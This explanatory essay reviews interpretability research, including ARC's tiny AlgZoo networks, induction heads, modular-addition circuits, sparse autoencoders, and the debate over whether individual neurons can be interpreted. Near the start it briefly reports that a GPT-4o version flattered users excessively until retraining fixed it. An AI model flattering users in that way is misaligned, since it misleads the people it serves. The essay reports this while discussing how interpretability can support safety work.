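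In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues against the view that neural networks are too complex to understand. He says they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on. But the 6502 is also a closed, deterministic system that people built, and methods from neuroscience still failed to explain it.

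Potts answers the complaint that interpretability has produced nothing useful by giving examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus designed the best image classifier of its time using a method for finding which inputs matter to a network's output. More recently, the discovery of a type of attention head that continues repeated patterns helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer.

Potts concedes more on safety. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural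 tests to fail eventually.

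## What it takes to read a small network completely

Most doubts about reverse-engineering neural networks concern large ones. In a few very small networks, researchers have worked out the algorithm from the weights and checked it in detail. These cases give some idea of how much work a complete explanation takes and how quickly it gets harder as networks grow.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which develops mathematical theory for AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks, in January 2026 and challenged other researchers to explain them. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

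### Ten weights

One of these networks has ten weights and works on lists of two numbers, where the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, which reads a list one number at a time and updates a few stored values, called the hidden state, after each. Here the hidden state h has two entries, one for each neuron. For a list x_0, x_1:

h_0 = (0, 0)

h_1 = ReLU(W_hh·h_0 + W_hi·x_0)

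h_2 = ReLU(W_hh·h_1 + W_hi·x_1)

logits = W_oh·h_2

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The logits are the scores of the two positions, 0 and 1, and the network's answer is the position with the higher score. After studying the trained network, ARC built a version by hand with these weights:

```
W_hi =   1        W_hh =  -1   1        W_oh =   1  -1
        -1                 1  -1                -1   1
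```

For the list 3, 1, the calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Before ReLU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read 3 | (3, −3) | Hidden state (3, 0) |
| Read 1 | (−3 + 1, 3 − 1) = (−2, 2) | Hidden state (0, 2) |
| Score the positions | No ReLU in this step | Logits (−2, 2) |

Position 1 has the higher score, and it does hold the smaller number.

The same thing happens for every other list. After the first number, the hidden state is (ReLU(x_0), ReLU(−x_0)). One entry is the absolute value of x_0 and the other is zero, so subtracting the second entry from the first gives x_0, whether it is positive or negative. W_hh does this subtraction, and the next hidden state is (ReLU(x_1 − x_0), ReLU(x_0 − x_1)). The logits are then x_1 − x_0 for position 0 and x_0 − x_1 for position 1. Unless the two numbers are equal, the smaller one gets the positive logit.

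The trained network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC first rescaled its neurons, which doesn't change what the network computes, and found that its weights have the same signs as the hand-built ones but different sizes. For any fixed combination of active and inactive neurons, a ReLU network is linear, so the gap between the two logits has a simple form:

logit of position 1 − logit of position 0 = a_0·x_0 − a_1·x_1

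In the hand-built network, a_0 and a_1 are both 2 for every list. In the trained network, they are positive numbers that take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of these regions, x_0 and x_1 are far enough apart that the network gives the right answer even though a_0 and a_1 differ. The other two regions contain the line where x_0 equals x_1, so the network is reliable there only if a_0 and a_1 are equal. Training made them equal in those two regions to within about 1 part in 2,048.

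Suppose a_0 is 1.0005 times a_1 and the list is 1, 1.0002. The gap is then slightly positive, so the network picks position 1, although position 0 holds the smaller number. Such mistakes happen only in a thin wedge between the line x_0 = x_1 and the slightly tilted line where the network changes its answer. ARC draws both numbers from a normal distribution, which favours no direction in the plane, so the error rate is the wedge's share of a full turn. An error of 1 in 2,048 in the slope tilts the line by half that angle in radians, and the wedge has two ends:

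error rate ≈ 2 × (1/2 × 1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The explanation therefore covers the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

### Two attention heads that continue a pattern

Elhage and colleagues studied much larger networks but simplified them in another way, by training transformers with attention layers and no MLP layers. Without MLPs, a transformer does almost nothing except multiply by matrices and add. A researcher can therefore multiply the matrices together in advance and write the model in terms of its input and output tokens. Let t_i be a list with a 1 for the token at position i and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Leaving out some details, such as how the model represents position, a one-layer model computes

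logits_i = t_i·W_E·W_U + Σ a_ij · t_j·W_E·W_OV·W_U

where the sum runs over all heads and all positions j up to i. W_E looks up a token's vector and W_U turns the final vector into scores.

The product W_E·W_U is a table with a row and a column for every token. It gives the effect of the current token on the score of each possible next token, such as the effect of "Barack" on "Obama". Each head has a similar table, W_E·W_OV·W_U, for the tokens it attends to. Olah argued that a weight makes sense only to someone who knows what it connects. Every number in these tables connects two tokens, so people can read the tables without working out what the entries of the residual stream mean.

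The attention numbers a_ij are the exception because they depend on the tokens in a more complicated way. To deal with this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice, first to record the attention numbers and then with those numbers held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

The tables also predict some odd mistakes. If one head makes the model more likely to write both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Where the head attends depends on "in" or "at", but its effect on the next word depends only on "keep", so it cannot make only the correct phrases more likely.

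A second layer makes a more powerful algorithm possible, because its heads can use what the first layer wrote. When a sequence contains A followed by B and A appears again later, two heads together predict B. Suppose the model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", and the text has already mentioned the name once:

1. At the first "ley", a head in layer 1 attends to the token just before it and adds a copy of "Durs" to the residual stream there. This is a previous-token head.
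2. When "Durs" appears again, a head in layer 2 compares it with the copies that the previous-token head left at every earlier position. The best match is at "ley".
3. The layer 2 head therefore attends to "ley" and raises its score as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this an induction head.

In the expanded formula, the comparison in step 2 is a single term in the attention score between positions i and j:

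t_i · M · t_(j−1)

M is a product of weight matrices from both heads. If its diagonal entries, which pair each token with itself, are large and the rest are small, the score is high when the token before position j matches the current token. The induction head then attends to j and copies the token there.

To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about which words follow which are useless on such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights, since the account requires M to match each token with itself and the head's output table to raise the score of the token it copies. Every induction head was extreme in both respects on a summary measure based on eigenvalues. They warn that this measure is strong evidence of copying but not proof.

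"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" was later corrected because of a bug in the software behind one of its diagrams. The corrected diagram still includes the previous-token head, but it shows that two of the induction heads also rely on another head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is therefore real but leaves out part of what the model does.

Elhage and colleagues ask whether they fully understand even a one-layer model. They compare their knowledge to understanding what it means to query a large database. They write, "There's no longer any algorithmic mystery", but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each head's table has 2.5 billion entries, far more than anyone can keep in mind. The method also doesn't work on MLP layers, which contain two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, because neurons respond nonlinearly. Large language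 models also form induction heads, but the same expansion cannot explain the rest of what they do.

### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 is like addition on a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer with an MLP learned to do this. The transformer has roughly 227,000 weights, based on the matrix sizes they give. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers in training and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

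It does this by turning addition into rotation. For a frequency k, the transformer represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. This places a on a circle, k·a/113 turns from the start. At frequency 14, for example, 100 is at 1,400/113 turns, or 44/113 after removing whole turns. The number 20 is at 54/113. Adding the two angles gives 98/113. This is the position of 7, the remainder when 100 + 20 is divided by 113, because 7 × 14 is 98. Whole turns don't change a position on the circle, so the transformer needs no separate step to find the remainder.

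To add the angles, the attention and MLP layers compute

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The final matrices then give each possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle but leaves almost no margin, since some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The transformer therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five waves peak together only at the right answer. If each had the same weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away on either side, would score about 2.6.

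Nanda and colleagues found this pattern throughout the weights using a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are strong in the table that turns input numbers into vectors, and later parts of the model make significant use of five. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores is almost entirely a combination of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

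They then changed the network to test whether it relies on these patterns, and measured the resulting loss, or prediction error. Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Pass on only the ten patterns from the neurons | 0.00000012 |
| Remove every frequency but the five from the scores | 0.00000007 |
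| Remove the ten patterns and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing the ten patterns makes the network do worse than guessing, while keeping them and removing nearly everything else slightly improves its performance, so the rest seems to be mostly noise.

The account Nanda and colleagues give is approximate, although they describe the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. The five waves account for 95% of the variation in the scores, and 79 neurons don't fit the formula well. The researchers could also test their account on every possible input, an advantage nobody has with a language model.

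Knowing the algorithm also helped explain grokking, in which transformers trained on this task memorise the training examples early and only much later, quite suddenly, start to get new ones right. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training, which they could do only because they had already identified them. They found that the network had built most of the circular algorithm gradually, while its performance on new examples was still poor. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers.

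Researchers found multiplication modulo a prime much harder to explain, because the same Fourier transform gave a mixture of all the frequencies instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of transform. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With a transform based on these exponents, the weights contain only a few frequencies, and the algorithm is again addition on a circle. A network can therefore look much less orderly than it is if researchers describe it in the wrong terms.

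Even for modular addition, other training settings can produce a different mechanism, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

### What ARC counts as a full explanation

ARC thinks it more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights, which finds the second-largest of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Despite substantial effort, it failed to fully explain a network with 432 weights that does the same for ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The modular addition network has about 500 times as many weights, so the number of weights cannot be the only difficulty. Part of the difference is that modular addition has an elegant solution, and part is that ARC expects more from an explanation.

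For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means deducing its accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. It calls the result a mechanistic estimate, and the 1-in-13,000 error rate is one. A very crude estimate for the 432-weight network would be 10% accuracy, because the network chooses among ten positions.

One compares the estimate with random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. If the true accuracy is p, the typical error after N samples is

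√(p(1 − p)/N)

For the 432-weight network, 10,000 samples give an error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate passes if it is at least as accurate with the same amount of computation. An estimate for a single network might be close by luck, so ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many noisy versions. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about the network, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, presents the conjecture as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

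ARC's stricter test is surprise accounting. It counts how many coincidences an explanation asks people to accept, measured in bits. A yes-or-no fact that could equally well have gone the other way costs one bit, and a match to within 1 part in 2,048 costs 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. Whatever the explanation leaves unexplained about the network's accuracy counts too. For the ten-weight network, the cost is:

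| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each weight in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a_0 and a_1 is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That a_0 and a_1 match to 1 part in 2,048 in two regions | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

ARC claims full understanding when the total surprise in an explanation is no more than the amount of selection done by training. If only one random setting of the weights in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, would work as well as the trained one, then training accounts for 40 bits of surprise. ARC considers 40 bits plausible for this network, since training probably had to make a_0 and a_1 nearly equal. An explanation that relies on many more coincidences than training could have produced is missing the reason for them.

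Checking every region separately works for six regions, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps or layers. In the 432-weight network, each of 16 neurons is active or inactive at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Most of these can never occur, but far too many remain to check separately. At 32 bits each, the weights take up only 13,824 bits, and training cannot have stored more information in them than that. An explanation that needs more than 13,824 one-bit checks has therefore already failed, and it would also take far longer than sampling.

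For the 32-weight network, ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries, which let one calculation cover several regions. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that the estimate passes the surprise test. ARC used what it learned to build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

### The network with 432 weights

In the 432-weight network, ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job. Two of them, numbered 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far and receive almost nothing from the other neurons. When the network reads a new number x, they change approximately as follows:

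neuron 2 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

neuron 4 ← ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Neuron 2 takes over the old maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount, if any, by which the new number exceeds it.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum (largest so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Neuron 7 holds the gap between the newest number and the largest so far. Neurons 1 and 6 do something similar, but each leaves out one recent number when taking the maximum, which helps because when the omitted number is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima and reaches 99% accuracy.

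But the hand-built network has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, and ARC could not match most of the neurons in one to neurons in the other. The remaining 11 neurons in the trained network mostly have many strong connections, so they don't separate into small groups. The descriptions of the other five are also approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated neurons. ARC therefore has a partial account of the algorithm but no good estimate of how often it works.

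Readers have since posted partial solutions in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One reader found that four neurons closely follow a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explains 99.2% of the variation in their activations, but the reader hadn't yet worked out how the weights produce it or studied most of the other neurons.

Martin Keane set every number in the list except the two largest to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100% and made its behaviour easier to see. As the network reads the simplified list, its hidden state moves along a spiral, and its position on the spiral indicates where the second-largest number was. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Removing almost any neuron badly damaged the network.

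Another commenter asked Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate. Keane replied with a way to work out which neurons are active at each step, which reduces all the steps after the second number to one matrix for each of the 90 possible pairs of positions. This simplifies the analysis but doesn't yet give the network's accuracy. The network makes no mistakes when the other eight numbers are zero, so its errors on ordinary lists must depend on those numbers, which the simplified account leaves out.

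ARC has meanwhile made progress on networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that passes an approximate probability distribution through a network instead of individual inputs. The method clearly beats sampling when the layers are wide, but ARC acknowledges that it breaks down as networks get deeper. ARC has started a public contest to improve on it, also using random networks. The contest's AIcrowd page describes trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

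### Whether the standard asks too much

An engineer can understand how an adder works without being able to calculate how often a particular chip will fail. Jonas and Kording's standard for understanding the 6502 likewise required an account of its modules, not of its failure rate. The accounts of induction heads and modular addition come close to that standard for the parts they cover, but neither derives the model's overall performance from its weights. If these accounts count as understanding, ARC's tests are too strict.

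ARC is strict because it hopes to use an understanding of a network to verify that the network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, as described in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It also supports related work on compact proofs, which use such an understanding to prove how well a network performs. An explanation that covers only the typical case is of little use for either purpose. For example, "It keeps track of the largest numbers so far" fairly describes part of the 432-weight network, but nobody could use it to predict which lists the network gets wrong.

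However, an algorithm could pass ARC's tests without anyone understanding the network in the ordinary sense, because it could produce an excellent estimate through millions of steps that no person could follow. ARC accepts this, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

ARC also argues that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, because language models can easily do the same tasks. This is persuasive about methods, since a method that fails on 432 weights is unlikely to explain billions completely. It is less persuasive about the tasks themselves, because a language model has room for a tidier solution than the small network's, though nothing in its training requires it to find one. The 432-weight network had to fit its solution into 16 neurons, while ARC's tidier version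 used 22.

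## Finding the units of meaning in a large transformer

An engineer who reads a 6502's memory knows that it comes in bytes. A transformer's file lists its neurons just as clearly, but the network doesn't necessarily store one piece of information in each. Olah argued that weights make no sense until researchers know what they connect, so researchers have to find a network's units before they can read its algorithms. Finding them in a network with ten weights took some algebra, but researchers still disagree about what the units are in large language models.

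### Neurons that respond to several things

Many artificial neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things, so a single neuron is often not a unit of meaning even though it is the obvious candidate. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sharkey and colleagues trace the idea of using neurons as units to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the single neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system.

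*DUNE* (2026) describes three neurons in Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, that each respond to several kinds of text. One responds to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose. Another responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The paper's method splits each neuron into about 20 subunits, some of which respond to narrow topics such as sports scores or cell biology.

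If a neuron responds to several kinds of text, a researcher can't tell from its activation alone which kind the model has detected. Ablating the neuron may also disturb several unrelated abilities.

### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which features overlap. The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Each feature gets a direction, and the directions are 120° apart:

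d_1 = (1, 0)

d_2 = (−1/2, √3/2)

d_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network stores an input (x_1, x_2, x_3) as the two-entry vector h = x_1·d_1 + x_2·d_2 + x_3·d_3. To read back feature i, it takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction d_i (multiplying matching entries and adding the results), then applies ReLU.

| Input | Stored as h | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
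| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is present, the overlap produces two false readings of −0.5. ReLU replaces both with zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. When two are present, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out and it recovers none of them.

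The alternative is to store two features exactly and drop the third. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and measure the error by adding up the squared differences between the input and the result. Dropping a feature costs 1 whenever that feature is present, so the average error is p. Overlapping costs 0.5 when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are:

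average error = 0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

| How often each feature is present | Error if one is dropped | Error if all three overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00015 |

Overlapping is better whenever p is below about 46%, and much better for rare features. Most properties of text are rare. Few passages are in Arabic, and even fewer are about the Golden Gate Bridge. Small networks trained on artificial data with rare features learn arrangements like this one.

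Large networks have far more room, because the number of directions that are almost perpendicular grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At most n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions. If any two unit-length directions may have a dot product between −ε and ε, a standard argument about random directions guarantees room for at least

e^(ε²n/4)

of them. Take ε = 0.1, which allows angles between about 84° and 96°. In 1,000 dimensions the formula guarantees only 12 directions, fewer than the 1,000 perpendicular ones that fit anyway. In 10,000 dimensions it guarantees 72 billion.

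The network can't use all of these directions at once, because small overlaps add up. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.01. If 100 features are active together, each reading is off by about 0.1, which a network can tolerate. With 10,000 active, the error is about 1, as large as the features themselves.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. If the two entries of h were neurons, all three features would change the first one. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways polysemanticity can arise, and the simplest is that features are perpendicular to one another but don't line up with the neurons. For example, two neurons can store one feature as (0.7, 0.7) and another as (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron responds to both features, but there are only two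 features in two dimensions and they don't interfere.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores features as overlapping directions, researchers have to find the directions without knowing the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to do this. It takes an activation vector h from the model, converts it into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds h from that list:

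z = ReLU(W·h + c)

ĥ = b + D·z

Each column of D is one direction in the learned dictionary, and each entry of z determines how much of that direction to add. Training adjusts all of these numbers over many activations to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using many dictionary entries, and λ determines how heavily.

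The three directions above show why the penalty is necessary. They add up to zero, so z = (1, 0, 0) and z = (2, 1, 1) both rebuild h = (1, 0) perfectly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the SAE's loss is lower for the first, which uses a single feature.

The penalty also makes the SAE learn values that are too small for every feature. The vector z = (0.95, 0, 0) gives a slightly lower loss than (1, 0, 0), because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes several designs that avoid this. TopK, for instance, keeps a fixed number of the largest entries.

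Pairs of features cause a different error. The input (1, 1, 0) gives h = (0.5, 0.87), and a search for the best z for this vector alone would find (1, 1, 0). But an SAE computes z in a single step, with the same W and c for every input. No choice of W and c gives the right z for every feature on its own and also for every pair.

The first large results were encouraging. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons and SAE features from a one-layer transformer on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. In 2024, Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers forced it to stay strongly active, the model described itself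 as the bridge. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 the same year.

### Problems with the dictionaries

An SAE never rebuilds the activations exactly, and the error matters more than it seems to. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the original vector at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq argued that the way papers reported their results obscured this, since a small rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training computation. Neel Nanda replied that this conversion is hard to do reliably, but OpenAI's own figure for its GPT-4 SAE was about a tenth. Studying a circuit also requires SAEs at several layers, which may make the damage worse.

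The dictionary's features depend on choices unrelated to the model, such as the dictionary's size. A larger dictionary may split one feature for a city into several for its bridges, weather and sports teams. A related problem is absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". The SAE can reduce its penalty on "short" by using only the "short" feature and having it carry the information about the first letter too. The S feature then stays at zero, even though "short" begins with S. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive feature therefore doesn't mean that the information is absent.

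Features also vary between training runs. When Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different random starting points, only about 30% of the features matched. The results also depend on how many entries the SAE keeps per input, and nobody knows the right number for a real language model. In experiments on artificial data, where the true features are known, TopK recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 entries but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

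In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such problems with a famous neuroscience experiment. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. This happened because they hadn't corrected for the huge number of statistical comparisons. SAEs can similarly yield plausible features from a network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

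In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A simple probe trained directly on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Classifiers that could use about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team reduced its work on SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which it published that December, described a wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

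The probe had an advantage because its trainers already knew what they were looking for. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe when the target is known, and with a direction taken directly from the activations when the aim is to change a model's behaviour. In a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, the direct method scored 84.5 and the SAE method 42.3, though the two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. According to the survey, SAEs are more useful for exploration, when researchers want a large set of features they can reuse for many questions.

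The survey also separates four claims that papers often conflate: that an SAE recovers the true features, that people can describe them, that the model uses them, and that they are useful for some task. One of these claims can be true of a feature while another is false. For example, a feature may predict whether a review is positive even though the model doesn't use it to make that judgement.

The method is still in use despite these problems. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, listed SAEs for new models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

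### The case for going back to neurons

Some researchers concluded that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb, the task in the "keys to the cabinet" example.

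Cammarata goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, arguing that superposition was a misdiagnosis and that researchers can study most neurons directly instead of training a second network to untangle them. He helped write *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that had said in an earlier post that neurons don't always correspond to single interpretable computations.

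Cammarata's first argument is about InceptionV1, the source of the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. He retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This shouldn't have been possible if a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated things. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that a neuron covered many kinds of car in smaller versions, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

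Cammarata also re-examined a circuit that he and Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination. He now says that no later neuron does so, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it. He says the neuron that responds to both cats and cars does so because they share a V shape.

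Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect related things as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

His estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, count neuron poles instead of neurons. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A negative activation reverses the vector that the neuron adds, so each sign can have its own job. In preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that:

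- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- about 2–4% are not yet understood

He says the exact figures depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak a response researchers include. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its seemingly unrelated responses came just before the word "boat". Cammarata's tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text. In small samples that he checked more closely, using strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

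The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives a more formal test using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few specialised groups of MLP neurons. Tigges and colleagues judge a neuron mainly by which components activate it and which use its output, and only secondarily by whether the texts that activate it look alike. Most neurons had a single role or one role that far outweighed the others. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons.

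| Test | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' activations to zero | Loss rises by 2.9% | An expert that is always on was left intact |
| Predict from the description whether a neuron will activate in a passage | 95% accuracy | The other passages were random text |
| Replace a neuron with activations predicted from its description | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage | Covers only strong activations |
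| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens | Does not cover its weaker responses |

The second result is less impressive than it sounds. If a neuron responds to passages about Colorado, almost any description that mentions the American West will distinguish those passages from random text. A harder test would compare them with passages about Utah. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for such near misses when researchers test descriptions of SAE features, and the same standard should apply to neurons.

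Tigges and colleagues focus on activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They justify this by showing that the model depends most on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) provided independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the Bible. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

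Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, a weakness they share with SAEs.

### Objections to the Goodfire claims

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, reports that several specialists were unconvinced by the essay. Potts called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and that the essay misleads the public about this. Cammarata replied that some readers had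 taken his claims too far, and acknowledged that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

A network could have many neurons with clear jobs and still store other information in combinations of neurons, which describing them one at a time would miss. Cammarata's examples depend on judgements about which things are related. Almost any two things have something in common, so a shared V shape is a convincing explanation for why a neuron responds to both cats and cars only if other V shapes activate it too. Tigges and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining a neuron's roles through its connections.

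testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection: the results depend on the text that the researchers tested. An explanation is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, and ordinary text may contain few such cases. The post asks for tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and on "glitch tokens", which are rare tokens that make models behave strangely.

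The most detailed criticism is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026). They point out that Tigges and colleagues reported sparsity for only one model and didn't count its always-on expert, whose neurons are active for every token. Including those neurons raises the share of active neurons that the model keeps from about 8% to about 18%, or to 12% if researchers rank all the neurons together.

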